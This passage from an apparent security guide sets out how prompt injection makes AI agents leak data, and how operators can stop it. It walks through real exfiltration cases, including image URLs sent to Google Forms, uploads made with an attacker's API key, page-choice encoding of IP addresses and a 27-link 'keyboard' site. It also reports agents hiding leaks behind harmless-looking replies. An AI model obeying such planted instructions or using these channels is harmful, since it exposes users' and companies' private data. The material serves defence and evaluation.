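| No domain-name lookups by the agent | No | Closes one route | Very little, if the proxy does the lookups |
| Images and link previews off | Only for requests made to display them | Closes two routes | Pictures and previews |
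| Check on each web address | No | Limits it to a few bits per visit | Personal or very new pages, such as a link to an invoice |

### Cut off the network or permit a few sites

An agent that only sorts files on its own machine needs no connection except to its language model. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands denies network access by default, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*.

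Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which one of its researchers persuaded an employee by email to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This was a direct injection, meaning the instructions were in the user's own prompt, so Claude had little reason to distrust them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented this.

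Most agents need to reach some websites, so their operators use an allowlist. A proxy outside the container can enforce it:

1. A program in the container asks the proxy to connect to a named site.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the site's IP address and connects.
4. If not, the proxy refuses and records the attempt.

The proxy must check a domain name before looking it up, because the lookup can carry the machine's host name to an attacker. Since the proxy does the lookups, the container doesn't need a resolver, and the operator can block all domain-name lookups from it. A command such as ping, which Rehberger used to get a key out of Claude Code, would fail.

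### What eBay's researchers found

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay compared an allowlist with instructions that tell the model to ignore planted text in *Silent Egress* (2026). They first made 480 attacks on an undefended agent that used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

In each run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The harness automatically fetched the page and gave its text to the model, along with invented sensitive data. The page included an instruction to send that data in a web request, supposedly to check the connection.

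The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, its description for search engines, its main text or the text of a link. The harness fetched the page either directly or through redirects, which send a visitor to another address. The instruction asked for the data either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

In 423 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's collection server. In 95% of these runs, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so someone who read only the replies would have missed almost every leak. The agent made no such request in 120 further runs with ordinary pages.

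The 88.1% figure counts any contact with the collection server, whatever the request contained. Averaged over all the combinations, the first request contained some of the sensitive data in about 61% of runs. The 88.1% figure understates how often the IP address was exposed, because the harness had already connected to the attacker's page in every run.

Redirects made almost no difference. Asking for the data in four pieces reduced the share of runs with any contact from 99% to 77%, probably because the model had more steps to get wrong. But each request contained only four characters of the secret, so a filter is less likely to recognise it.

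For these split secrets, Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of runs (Leak@1) and that at least one of the first three requests did in 15.8% (Leak@3). One of these figures must be wrong, because every run counted in Leak@1 also counts in Leak@3. The mistake is probably in Leak@3, since the Leak@1 figure matches their detailed results.

They then tested defences, with the instruction in the page's main text and 30 runs for each defence.

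| Defence | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark outside text as untrusted | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and tags together | 56.7% |
| Allowlist | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% |

The model followed instructions from web content in two thirds of the runs, even though the stricter prompt prohibited this. Adding the tags prevented only three more leaks, which could be chance. With the allowlist, the model tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, but the harness blocked every attempt.

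The results for the three filters are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing "collect", and the attacker's server used such a path. The word filter looked for "secret" and "api_key", and the example key in the study contains both.

The agent also made oddly few attempts to contact the attacker, in only 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the filter for random-looking text. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text while that filter is on, but it is unclear why it would, since the filter examines a request only after the model has written it.

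The filter for random-looking text would also miss most system details. It blocked values of more than 10 characters with an entropy above 4 bits per character. Entropy here measures how varied the characters are, and for a text of *n* characters it can't exceed log₂ *n*. The host name billing-prod-02 has 15 characters, so its entropy can't exceed 3.9 and the filter would let it through.

Lan and colleagues deliberately made the test easy for the attacker. They gave the model very few standing instructions and put the sensitive data in its context, so the agent didn't have to find anything. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. But attacks on the best models in PromptArmor's benchmark succeeded only 2% to 10% of the time, which suggests otherwise.

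The 88.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a current agent. The allowlist result is more likely to apply to other agents, because an allowlist works the same way no matter how readily the model follows injected instructions. But Lan and colleagues tested only web requests. An allowlist in the web tool would not stop a domain-name lookup from the shell, so the proxy should handle all of the container's traffic.

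### Permitted sites where strangers can store data

The attacker's address in eBay's test was not on the allowlist. In several real products, however, attackers could send data to their own accounts on a permitted site.

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's computer. It runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a few domains, including api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs to work. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated a leak through this domain.

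PromptArmor gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file that contained hidden instructions and an API key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload a loan estimate to that account, and Cowork never asked for approval. PromptArmor showed this with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and got a similar leak from the stronger Opus 4.5.

Rehberger had already described the route in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the flaw then but didn't fix it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that, after the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes the same route in Anthropic's chat service.

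Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy lets a request reach Anthropic only if it carries the token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic couldn't do this check on its own servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. Anthropic now thinks of each domain on an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning the agent can use every function the domain offers.

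The email app Superhuman had a similar problem with images. Its Content Security Policy, a list of sites the browser may load content from, included docs.google.com. Anyone can create a form there, and Google Forms accepts answers written into a web address, so a browser can submit a form just by requesting that address as an image.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which researchers sent a user an email containing a planted instruction. The user didn't have to open it. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, Superhuman's AI wrote an image address containing text from other emails, and the browser submitted that text to the attacker's form. One reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported this on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman turned off the affected features the following Monday and released further fixes until 11 January.

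In the Cowork and Superhuman cases, the connection went to Anthropic or Google, so the attacker didn't get the victim's IP address. Sending data through a permitted site like these can therefore hide the IP address from the attacker but still reveal the host name.

An attacker can learn what an agent has read without receiving any text from it. Until version 2.1.163, Claude Code opened any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking for approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that Hugging Face counts such a request as a download. An attacker could publish several files there, tell the agent to fetch a particular one depending on what it had read, and then check the download counts to see which file it fetched. Anthropic removed Hugging Face from the list of sites that Claude Code opens without approval,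 according to dyb, a blogger who wrote about this series of leaks.

A permitted domain can also get a new owner. The business software company Salesforce still permitted images from a domain whose registration had expired. Willison describes in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* how security researchers registered the domain and received the email addresses of sales leads from Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce corrected its list of permitted domains and added a check on the links its agent can produce.

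An operator should therefore find out whether strangers can upload files, create forms or see visit counts on each permitted site and its subdomains, and whether the domain still belongs to the same company. Anthropic's fetch tool automatically permits every subdomain of a listed domain, which is unsafe if the domain belongs to a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain.

Developers can restrict which domains Codex can reach in the cloud and which types of web request it can make, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Allowing only requests that read pages helps but is not enough, because the Google form and Hugging Face routes both worked with such requests.

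Some tools may not go through the allowlist. In Cowork, web search and web fetch bypass the network controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. The operator has to restrict or turn off those tools separately.

The allowlist itself can help an attacker find a usable site. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* examined the agents that Anthropic hosts for developers, as they were in April 2026. Any program in the sandbox could read the proxy token, which contained the full list of permitted hosts and some details about the customer's organisation. A planted instruction could ask the agent for this information as easily as for the machine's host name.

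### Check each web address

OpenAI decided not to rely on a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT. Such a list would exclude much of the web, and people who see too many warnings start clicking through them without thinking. Many trusted sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain can miss the real destination. A proxy that handles every connection avoids the redirect problem because it checks the second site too.

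*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the rule OpenAI uses instead. ChatGPT and its agents automatically load a web address only if OpenAI's index of the public web already contains that exact address. The crawler that builds the index has no access to anyone's conversations, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain a user's private data.

Suppose an attacker's page is in the index and a planted instruction tells the agent to add the host name to the page's address. The crawler has never found the resulting address, so ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

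OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism is designed to detect when information the assistant learned in a conversation would be sent to a third party, according to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The check also covers pages opened in OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and searches by OpenAI's research agent. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before reaching this check because the model refuses.

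Safe Url doesn't hide the source address. An attacker can publish an ordinary page, wait for the crawler to find it, and then get an agent to open it. In ChatGPT, the attacker would normally get one of OpenAI's addresses. Atlas runs on the user's computer, so the attacker would presumably get the user's own address.

The rule prevents an attacker from making up a new link for each email, but the attacker could publish 500 pages in advance and send each of 500 companies a link to a different one. A visit to page 57 would then identify the company that was sent that link, although nothing in the link looks private.

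### What the choice of page can convey

An agent can also leak information by choosing which page to open. If it can open any one of *N* known pages, its choice conveys up to log₂ *N* bits. Two pages allow one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and 256 pages allow eight bits.

A 32-bit IPv4 address consists of four numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker could publish 256 pages numbered from 0 to 255, wait until they are in the index, and plant an instruction for the agent to open the page for each number in the server's address. For the private address 10.0.4.17, the agent would open pages 10, 0, 4 and 17. The attacker would get the whole address in four visits, and each visit would pass OpenAI's check.

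| Known pages | Bits per visit | Visits needed for an IPv4 address |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 256 | 8 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 2 |

Longer details take more visits to send. The host name, operating system and user name from billing-prod-02 total 49 characters, so sending them one character per visit would take 49 visits. That many visits to one site would stand out in a log, but four might not. An attacker who only wants to know which of eight operating systems the server runs needs one visit.

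Rehberger described a version of this attack in 2023, with one page for each letter. He points out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges the weakness in its technical paper. The same method got past an earlier check in ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

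Rehberger still considers OpenAI's rule "a significant improvement", because attacks now take more work. He suggests that OpenAI could also keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or stop an agent from visiting the same page twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt the simple scheme for an address such as 10.0.0.10, because the agent has to visit two of the pages twice. An attacker with 1,024 pages could get around this by using a separate set of 256 for each of the four numbers in the address. The visits could then arrive in any order.

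He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features. Something like this seems to have happened in Codex. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a leak through the same Google Forms method that had worked on Superhuman. The image address contained the text of the user's emails, so OpenAI's crawler can't have seen it before. The check would therefore have blocked the image if Codex had applied it. PromptArmor reported the leak on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

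### The restriction on Claude's fetch tool

Anthropic's web_fetch tool instead restricts addresses by where Claude got them. According to a version of Anthropic's document *Web fetch tool* from before July 2026, the tool opened only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user's messages, the developer's own tools, or earlier searches and fetched pages. It refused any address that Claude had put together itself, so an instruction to add a host name to a link would fail.

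When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison pointed out a weakness in this rule. Many applications insert outside text, such as an email, into what the model receives as the user's message. A link in that text then counts as the user's own. If the supplier agent used web_fetch, it could open the link in the attacker's email but couldn't add anything to the URL. The attacker would learn that someone had opened the link, but would see only an Anthropic IP address.

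Anthropic has since added an option that stops the tool from opening addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools. If the supplier agent's mail arrives as a tool result, this option would block links in it, including links to real invoices.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul published a way to get personal data out through web_fetch without making Claude put together an address. The tool could open links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop that worked like a keyboard:

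1. The first page told Claude that it had to identify its user before it could continue, by finding the user's profile letter by letter.
2. The page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen.
3. Claude opened the link for the first letter of the user's name and got a new page with 27 more links.
4. Claude continued in this way, and the website's log recorded each letter.

Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, employer and home city, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. The site showed the pages used for this only to visitors whose request headers identified them as Claude. A person who opened the link to check whether it was safe would have seen an ordinary website.

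In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb calculates that each visit conveyed log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75. The whole attack took roughly 30 visits and carried about 143 bits. At that rate, an IPv4 address would take seven visits.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches. This makes the tool less useful for reading documentation or articles spread over several pages. As a compromise, dyb suggests letting the agent follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would suit someone researching a topic with a chatbot, but not the supplier agent, which answers its mail with no user present to name sites.

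OpenAI's rule would probably have stopped Paul's attack after a few letters. Each step has 27 choices, so the first four letters alone have more than 500,000 possible pages, and the index is unlikely to contain them all. The 256 numbered pages, however, would pass OpenAI's check but not Anthropic's current one, unless their addresses were in the email or a search returned them.

Developers can also limit how many pages web_fetch opens, although the documentation listed no default limit. With a limit of five, Paul would have obtained about four letters, since the first visit only opened the site. The limit would do little against numbered pages whose links were all in the email, because four visits are enough to send an IP address.

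### Turn off live browsing and automatic images

People who use ChatGPT with sensitive information can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside its own network, so an attacker's website can't see ChatGPT's IP address or which page it opens.

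According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not display images in its replies. Search results can be out of date or missing. Willison (2026) wrote that the feature "looks really good to me".

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the OpenAI product most likely to have access to a developer's own machine. It also doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in an organisation's workspace. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow an action in an app, such as creating a document, unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result.

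An operator who builds a chat window for an agent can block outside images with a Content Security Policy. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported data leaks through images there. The policy should permit no outside sites if possible, since a single permitted domain was enough to leak data from Superhuman.

The operator also has to consider messages that the agent sends to its own user, because they can leak data even if they never leave the user's mailbox. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval. Willison describes how such an email could contain an image hosted on an outside server, with private data in the image's address. When the user opened the email, it loaded the image and sent the data to that server. The data could include links for downloading the user's files without logging in.

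Sending these messages as plain text avoids the problem with images. In a chat app, the operator also needs to turn off link previews, because they work even with plain text.

### Apply the limits to the supplier agent

The company could set up the agent on billing-prod-02 like this:

1. The container can connect only to the proxy and can't look up domain names.
2. The proxy permits the language model's API and the billing sites of known suppliers. It replaces any API key the agent supplies with the company's own, so that the agent can't upload files to an attacker's account.
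3. The agent passes links to other sites to the bookkeeper instead of opening them.
4. The mail service, which runs outside the container, sends replies only to the person who wrote the message. It sends them as plain text without attachments.

If an attacker now sends a link to an unknown site, the proxy blocks the connection and the attacker's server receives nothing. But if the bookkeeper opens the link from home, the attacker gets the bookkeeper's home IP address. Opening unknown links in a browser hosted by another company would be safer.

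The list of billing sites will need updating whenever a supplier changes its billing provider, because real invoices will fail until the new site is added. The bookkeeper will probably ask for it to be added straight away, but someone should first check whether strangers can open accounts there. If a supplier shares invoices through a general file-sharing service, allowing the whole domain would let an attacker share files through it too.

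The limit on recipients stops the agent from forwarding the mail archive to an unrelated address. It doesn't stop a leak to the attacker in the example, because the agent is replying to the attacker's own email. The mail service can hold any message that contains billing-prod-02 or 10.0.4.17, but a planted instruction could ask the agent to spell the name backwards or write the numbers as words. If the agent finds the real host name in an old email and follows that instruction, the attacker will still receive the name.

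## Limit what untrusted text can make the agent do

A filter on outgoing mail won't recognise a host name that the model has spelled backwards. To prevent that leak, the company has to stop the attacker's text from influencing the agent's tool calls. Some defences try to get the model or a person to refuse the injected request. Others restrict what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text, whatever the model decides.

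### Train the model to ignore instructions in tool results

In eBay's test, two thirds of leaks still got through when the system prompt forbade following planted text, so developers also train models to ignore such text. A method called SecAlign puts a planted instruction in the data part of a prompt and trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores the instruction over one that follows it. An earlier method, StruQ, trains only on correct answers.

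*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained in these ways using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks for agents. The attacks in the table imitate the user and name the tool to call. The 8B models did only the banking and chat tasks.

| Model | Training against injection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
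| Llama 3 8B | None | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 17.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 23.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign | 78.3% | 0.8% |

The small model completed a third to a half fewer tasks. The large model completed more, mostly because MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, also trained it to write tool calls without errors such as a missing bracket. These attacks came from a fixed set, and MetaSecAlign did much worse when attackers could adapt.

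Models often carry out an attack even when their internal activity shows that they have encountered one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* describes classifiers trained on the internal activity of eight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On unfamiliar attacks and tasks, the classifiers ranked an injected case above a clean one at least 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

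When the classifier detected an injection, the harness began the model's reasoning with a short passage about the risk. Attack success fell from 34.6% to 0% on Qwen3.5-27B, and from 47.2% to 2.9% on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't apply it directly. But the classifier for Qwen3-8B also worked on transcripts from other models, so a small open model could perhaps monitor a closed one.

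### Why a request for diagnostics is hard to recognise

Mail administrators ask for server names and network settings when messages go missing, so the attacker's exact words in the supplier example could be an honest request if they came from the company's IT staff. They are an attack because of who sent them and where the answer goes, and a filter that checks only the text can't determine either.

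OpenAI compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email, reported to it in 2025, that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The email said that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked four commercial and open filters. They got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office policy, so filters strict enough to catch them would also block many more genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

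Models may also be more likely to reveal diagnostics than credentials. ORBIT, the benchmark that Argus's developers built to test it, has 15 scenarios with a planted instruction to reveal credentials and 15 with one to leak internal diagnostics. The table shows how often each model complied without any added defence.

| Model | Credentials | Internal diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |
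| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.7% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

An operator who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with requests for credentials would have concluded that it was safe. The type of information may not explain the whole difference, because the credential requests were in operating manuals and the diagnostic requests were in software build logs. The rates are also higher than they would be for a single attempt, because a scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any of five runs worked.

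### Ask a person to approve

A harness can ask someone to approve a tool call before it runs. If it asks too often, people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people miss attacks.

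The software site Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall over time. It still missed 116, and an attacker can design a command to get past such a check, as Rehberger did with Claude Code's auto mode.

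People also approve requests for reasons other than fatigue. Suppose the supplier agent asks the bookkeeper for permission to look up the server's network settings "to resolve a delivery fault". The bookkeeper can't tell whether the fault is real or the settings are sensitive. Refusing might hold up a payment, and approving does no visible harm.

People seem to review larger decisions better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

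For the supplier agent, it would make sense to require approval for only a few actions:

- connecting to a site for the first time
- writing to anyone outside the current conversation
- running a program that the agent has just downloaded
- changing the agent's own settings or permissions

Approval requests should go to someone who can judge them, so requests about programs should go to the IT staff. Each request should show the exact destination and the data to be sent, because the model's explanation may repeat the attacker's. The harness also has to get approval before it connects. If it fetches a page before requesting approval for the agent to use it, the attacker will already have the IP address.

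OpenAI recommends putting an agent under the same controls as a human employee in the same job. A customer service worker will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, so the company's software caps the refunds the worker can issue.

### Give the agent at most two of three abilities

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a similar limit on the whole agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

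- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property is broader because it includes actions such as deleting a file.

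The supplier agent has all three. If the company removes A, the agent can't read suppliers' emails, and if it removes C, the agent can't answer them. Removing B is the most practical choice. The agent would lose the shell and the mail archive and run in a container with nothing sensitive in it.

That agent would satisfy the rule, but the rule, like the trifecta, doesn't cover disclosure by connecting, which needs only A and C. An agent with A and C can also do other damage, such as deleting every message in the mailbox. The Rule of Two is a good way to find the agents that most need attention, but an agent that satisfies it isn't necessarily safe.

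### Keep the reader away from the tools

Because the rule applies to a session, a company could split the work between two agents, one that reads the emails and one that has the tools. This doesn't help if the first agent can pass arbitrary text to the second.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a central agent gave work to a database agent and an email agent. The attacker could not read the private table of employees' social security numbers, but could put text in a public table. When someone with access to both tables asked an innocent question about an employee, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the numbers. It then got the central agent to have them emailed to the attacker. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack.

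Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, restrict what the reader can pass on. In one of their examples, the main agent needs the names and email addresses of some colleagues:

1. Before it calls a tool, the main agent states which fields it will accept, here a list of names and addresses.
2. The harness runs the tool and gives the result to a temporary worker agent, which has seen neither the user's request nor the conversation.
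3. The worker extracts the names and addresses. If the result contains a planted instruction, only the worker reads it.
4. If the worker tries to use a tool that changes something, another model checks the call against the user's request. It sees the earlier tool calls but not the text the worker read.
5. If it refuses, a further model deletes anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. After a set number of attempts, the worker reports failure.
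6. The main agent receives the completed fields, and the harness discards the rest.

In an ordinary agent, an injected instruction stays in the conversation and can influence every later step. Wen and colleagues found that in tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction was in the first tool result, but only 15.4% when it was in the second. Discarding the text after one step removes the attack's chances to succeed at later steps.

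With GPT-4o mini, AgentSys reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 0.78%. Separation alone, without the checks in steps 4 and 5, reduced successful attacks to 2.19%. The agent completed slightly more tasks with AgentSys but used about four times as many tokens. With GPT-5.1, a better model, AgentSys reduced successful attacks from 3.8% to 0.3%, but the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks, compared with 84.8% without AgentSys.

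A text field can still contain an instruction, for example after a person's name. The harness checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format, so a worker could also add a field the main agent didn't request.

AgentSys would probably not stop an agent from revealing its IP address by connecting to an attacker's server. It skips the check in step 4 for tools that only read, and fetching a page would most likely count as reading, so a worker that found the attacker's link could open it. The main agent's own tool calls also go unchecked.

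### Check what caused each tool call

Another approach is to track which inputs influenced a tool call and block the call if untrusted text caused it. CaMeL, a design from 2025, plans the task from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, and records where each value in the plan came from. No attack in He and colleagues' fixed set succeeded against it. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed only 38.0% of tasks, compared with 57.6% for the undefended agent, and took 165 seconds per task instead of 11. It would suit the supplier agent badly, because that agent has to read the email to learn what its task is.

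AttriGuard lets the agent read first and then tests each call by repeating the decision. In He and colleagues' example, an agent fetches a web page with a planted instruction and tries to send a message:

1. AttriGuard holds the call while another model rewrites the page to make it less commanding. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the page asks for one.
2. The agent's model receives the same history again, with the rewritten page in place of the original, and proposes its next step.
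3. This time it doesn't propose a message. AttriGuard concludes that the page caused the original call, and blocks it.
4. The agent gets a warning instead of a result and continues with the user's task.

On a harmless page, the agent proposes to save a note both times, so AttriGuard allows it. If the agent proposes the same tool both times but with different details, a separate model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.

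In tests by He and colleagues, the agent completed 61.8% of tasks when it saw only the rewritten page, down from 70.6%, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in the fixed set on four models, with a drop of about 3% in completed tasks. The drop was roughly 20% for Llama 3.3 70B on travel tasks. These can take up to 18 tool calls, and each extra call is another chance for the two runs to differ by accident. Tasks took about three times as long, which hardly matters for answering invoices.

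He and colleagues left out cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker could edit. An instruction to open any invoice a supplier links to is similar. The agent would probably open the link in both runs, so AttriGuard would allow it.

### Hold connections in the kernel

Argus checks an agent's actions in the Linux kernel and doesn't depend on how the agent's model interprets a text. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (November 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder, where one file contains an instruction to upload the user's AWS credentials.

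1. Argus records the user's request and works out what it permits, which is to read and change files in that folder. The operator has also permitted a site for downloading Python software.
2. The agent follows the planted instruction and runs a command that reads the credentials. Argus lets it but marks the command as having handled sensitive data.
3. The command passes the credentials to an upload program, and the mark passes with them.
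4. The upload program tries to connect to the attacker's server. The kernel holds the connection before anything goes out.
5. The server is neither in the user's request nor on the operator's list. A separate language model then judges whether the task needs the connection, and decides that it doesn't.
6. Argus ends the upload program. The agent sees that the command failed and returns to the test.

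Argus blocks any connection that no check approves in time, so the attacker's server never gets the source address. Of these three designs, only Argus is built to stop an agent from revealing its address by connecting.

Argus's average defence rate of 74.1% includes attacks that the models refused on their own. The four models avoided about 45% of attacks without Argus, so it added 28.6 percentage points. Argus did well against leaks of internal diagnostics, cutting their success rate from 100% to zero on GPT-5.1 and from 100% to 6.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

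Argus did worse against instructions in web pages, files and search results. On three of the models, between 53.3% and 80% of these attacks still succeeded, because they used the same kinds of file access and web requests as ordinary tasks. Argus also raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2, although the agent usually recovered and finished the task.

On GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped all of the attacks in AgentDojo but only 54.8% of those in ORBIT. ORBIT's agents run real shell commands, while AgentDojo simulates its tools, so ORBIT's results are more relevant to operators whose agents have a shell.

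### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most developers test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording until something works. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. Their programs generated attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

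The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, and from as low as 1% to more than 95% against two defences that rely on careful prompt wording. On a selection of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the people in the contest, taken together, succeeded every time.

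These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. For example, their search program had access to how suspicious each attempt looked to the filters. But a criminal can practise on a private copy of a popular agent, and can check the log for a planted link to see which wording got the agent to open it.

He and colleagues adapted the search method to test AttriGuard. They gave the attacker a description of each defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

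| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a trained filter | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| A second model that deletes planted instructions | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON, which repeats the run with the user's request hidden | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

Raising the attacker's limit to 500 tries didn't help against AttriGuard. But even adaptive tests can give very different results for the same defense. MetaSecAlign failed in 24.6% of cases in these tests, which ran it on Llama 3.3 70B, and in 96% of cases in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

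Every attack that beat AttriGuard tried to get the agent to visit a website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Opening the page seemed like a sensible way to help with the user's task, so the agent did it in both runs. Zenity's posts on Moltbook worked similarly. The 6.6% figure is somewhat reassuring for an operator worried about stolen files, but it is not a reliable guide to the risk that an agent reveals information by connecting to a website, because the attacks that succeeded were of this kind.

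AgentSys also held up fairly well. An automated attacker that kept refining its text succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% in banking tasks. Argus was tested much less, on six adaptive scenarios per model, and half succeeded on three of the four models.

The newer designs therefore seem to answer part of the 2025 criticism. They make it much harder for an automated attacker to cause an action unrelated to the task. But human attackers, who were the strongest in 2025, have not yet tested AttriGuard or AgentSys in a large contest.

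### The supplier agent under Argus

Suppose the company runs Argus on the original billing-prod-02, where the agent still has its shell and fetch tool. Argus takes the user's request only from sources such as the command line or keyboard input, and ignores the system prompt. The company would therefore include the task in the command that starts the agent, telling it to answer invoice emails through the company's mail server. It would also add the language model's API to the permitted sites. The harness would also have to avoid delivering incoming emails as keyboard input, because Argus could then treat the attacker's text as the user's request.

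| Event | What Argus does | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the attacker's email | Grants no permission because of it | Nothing |
| The fetch tool tries to connect to the attacker's page | Holds the connection, finds no permission and ends the program | Nothing |
| The shell looks up the host name and network settings | Lets the commands run | Nothing yet |
| The agent replies with the details | Lets the message go, because the task permits the mail server | billing-prod-02 and 10.0.4.17 |

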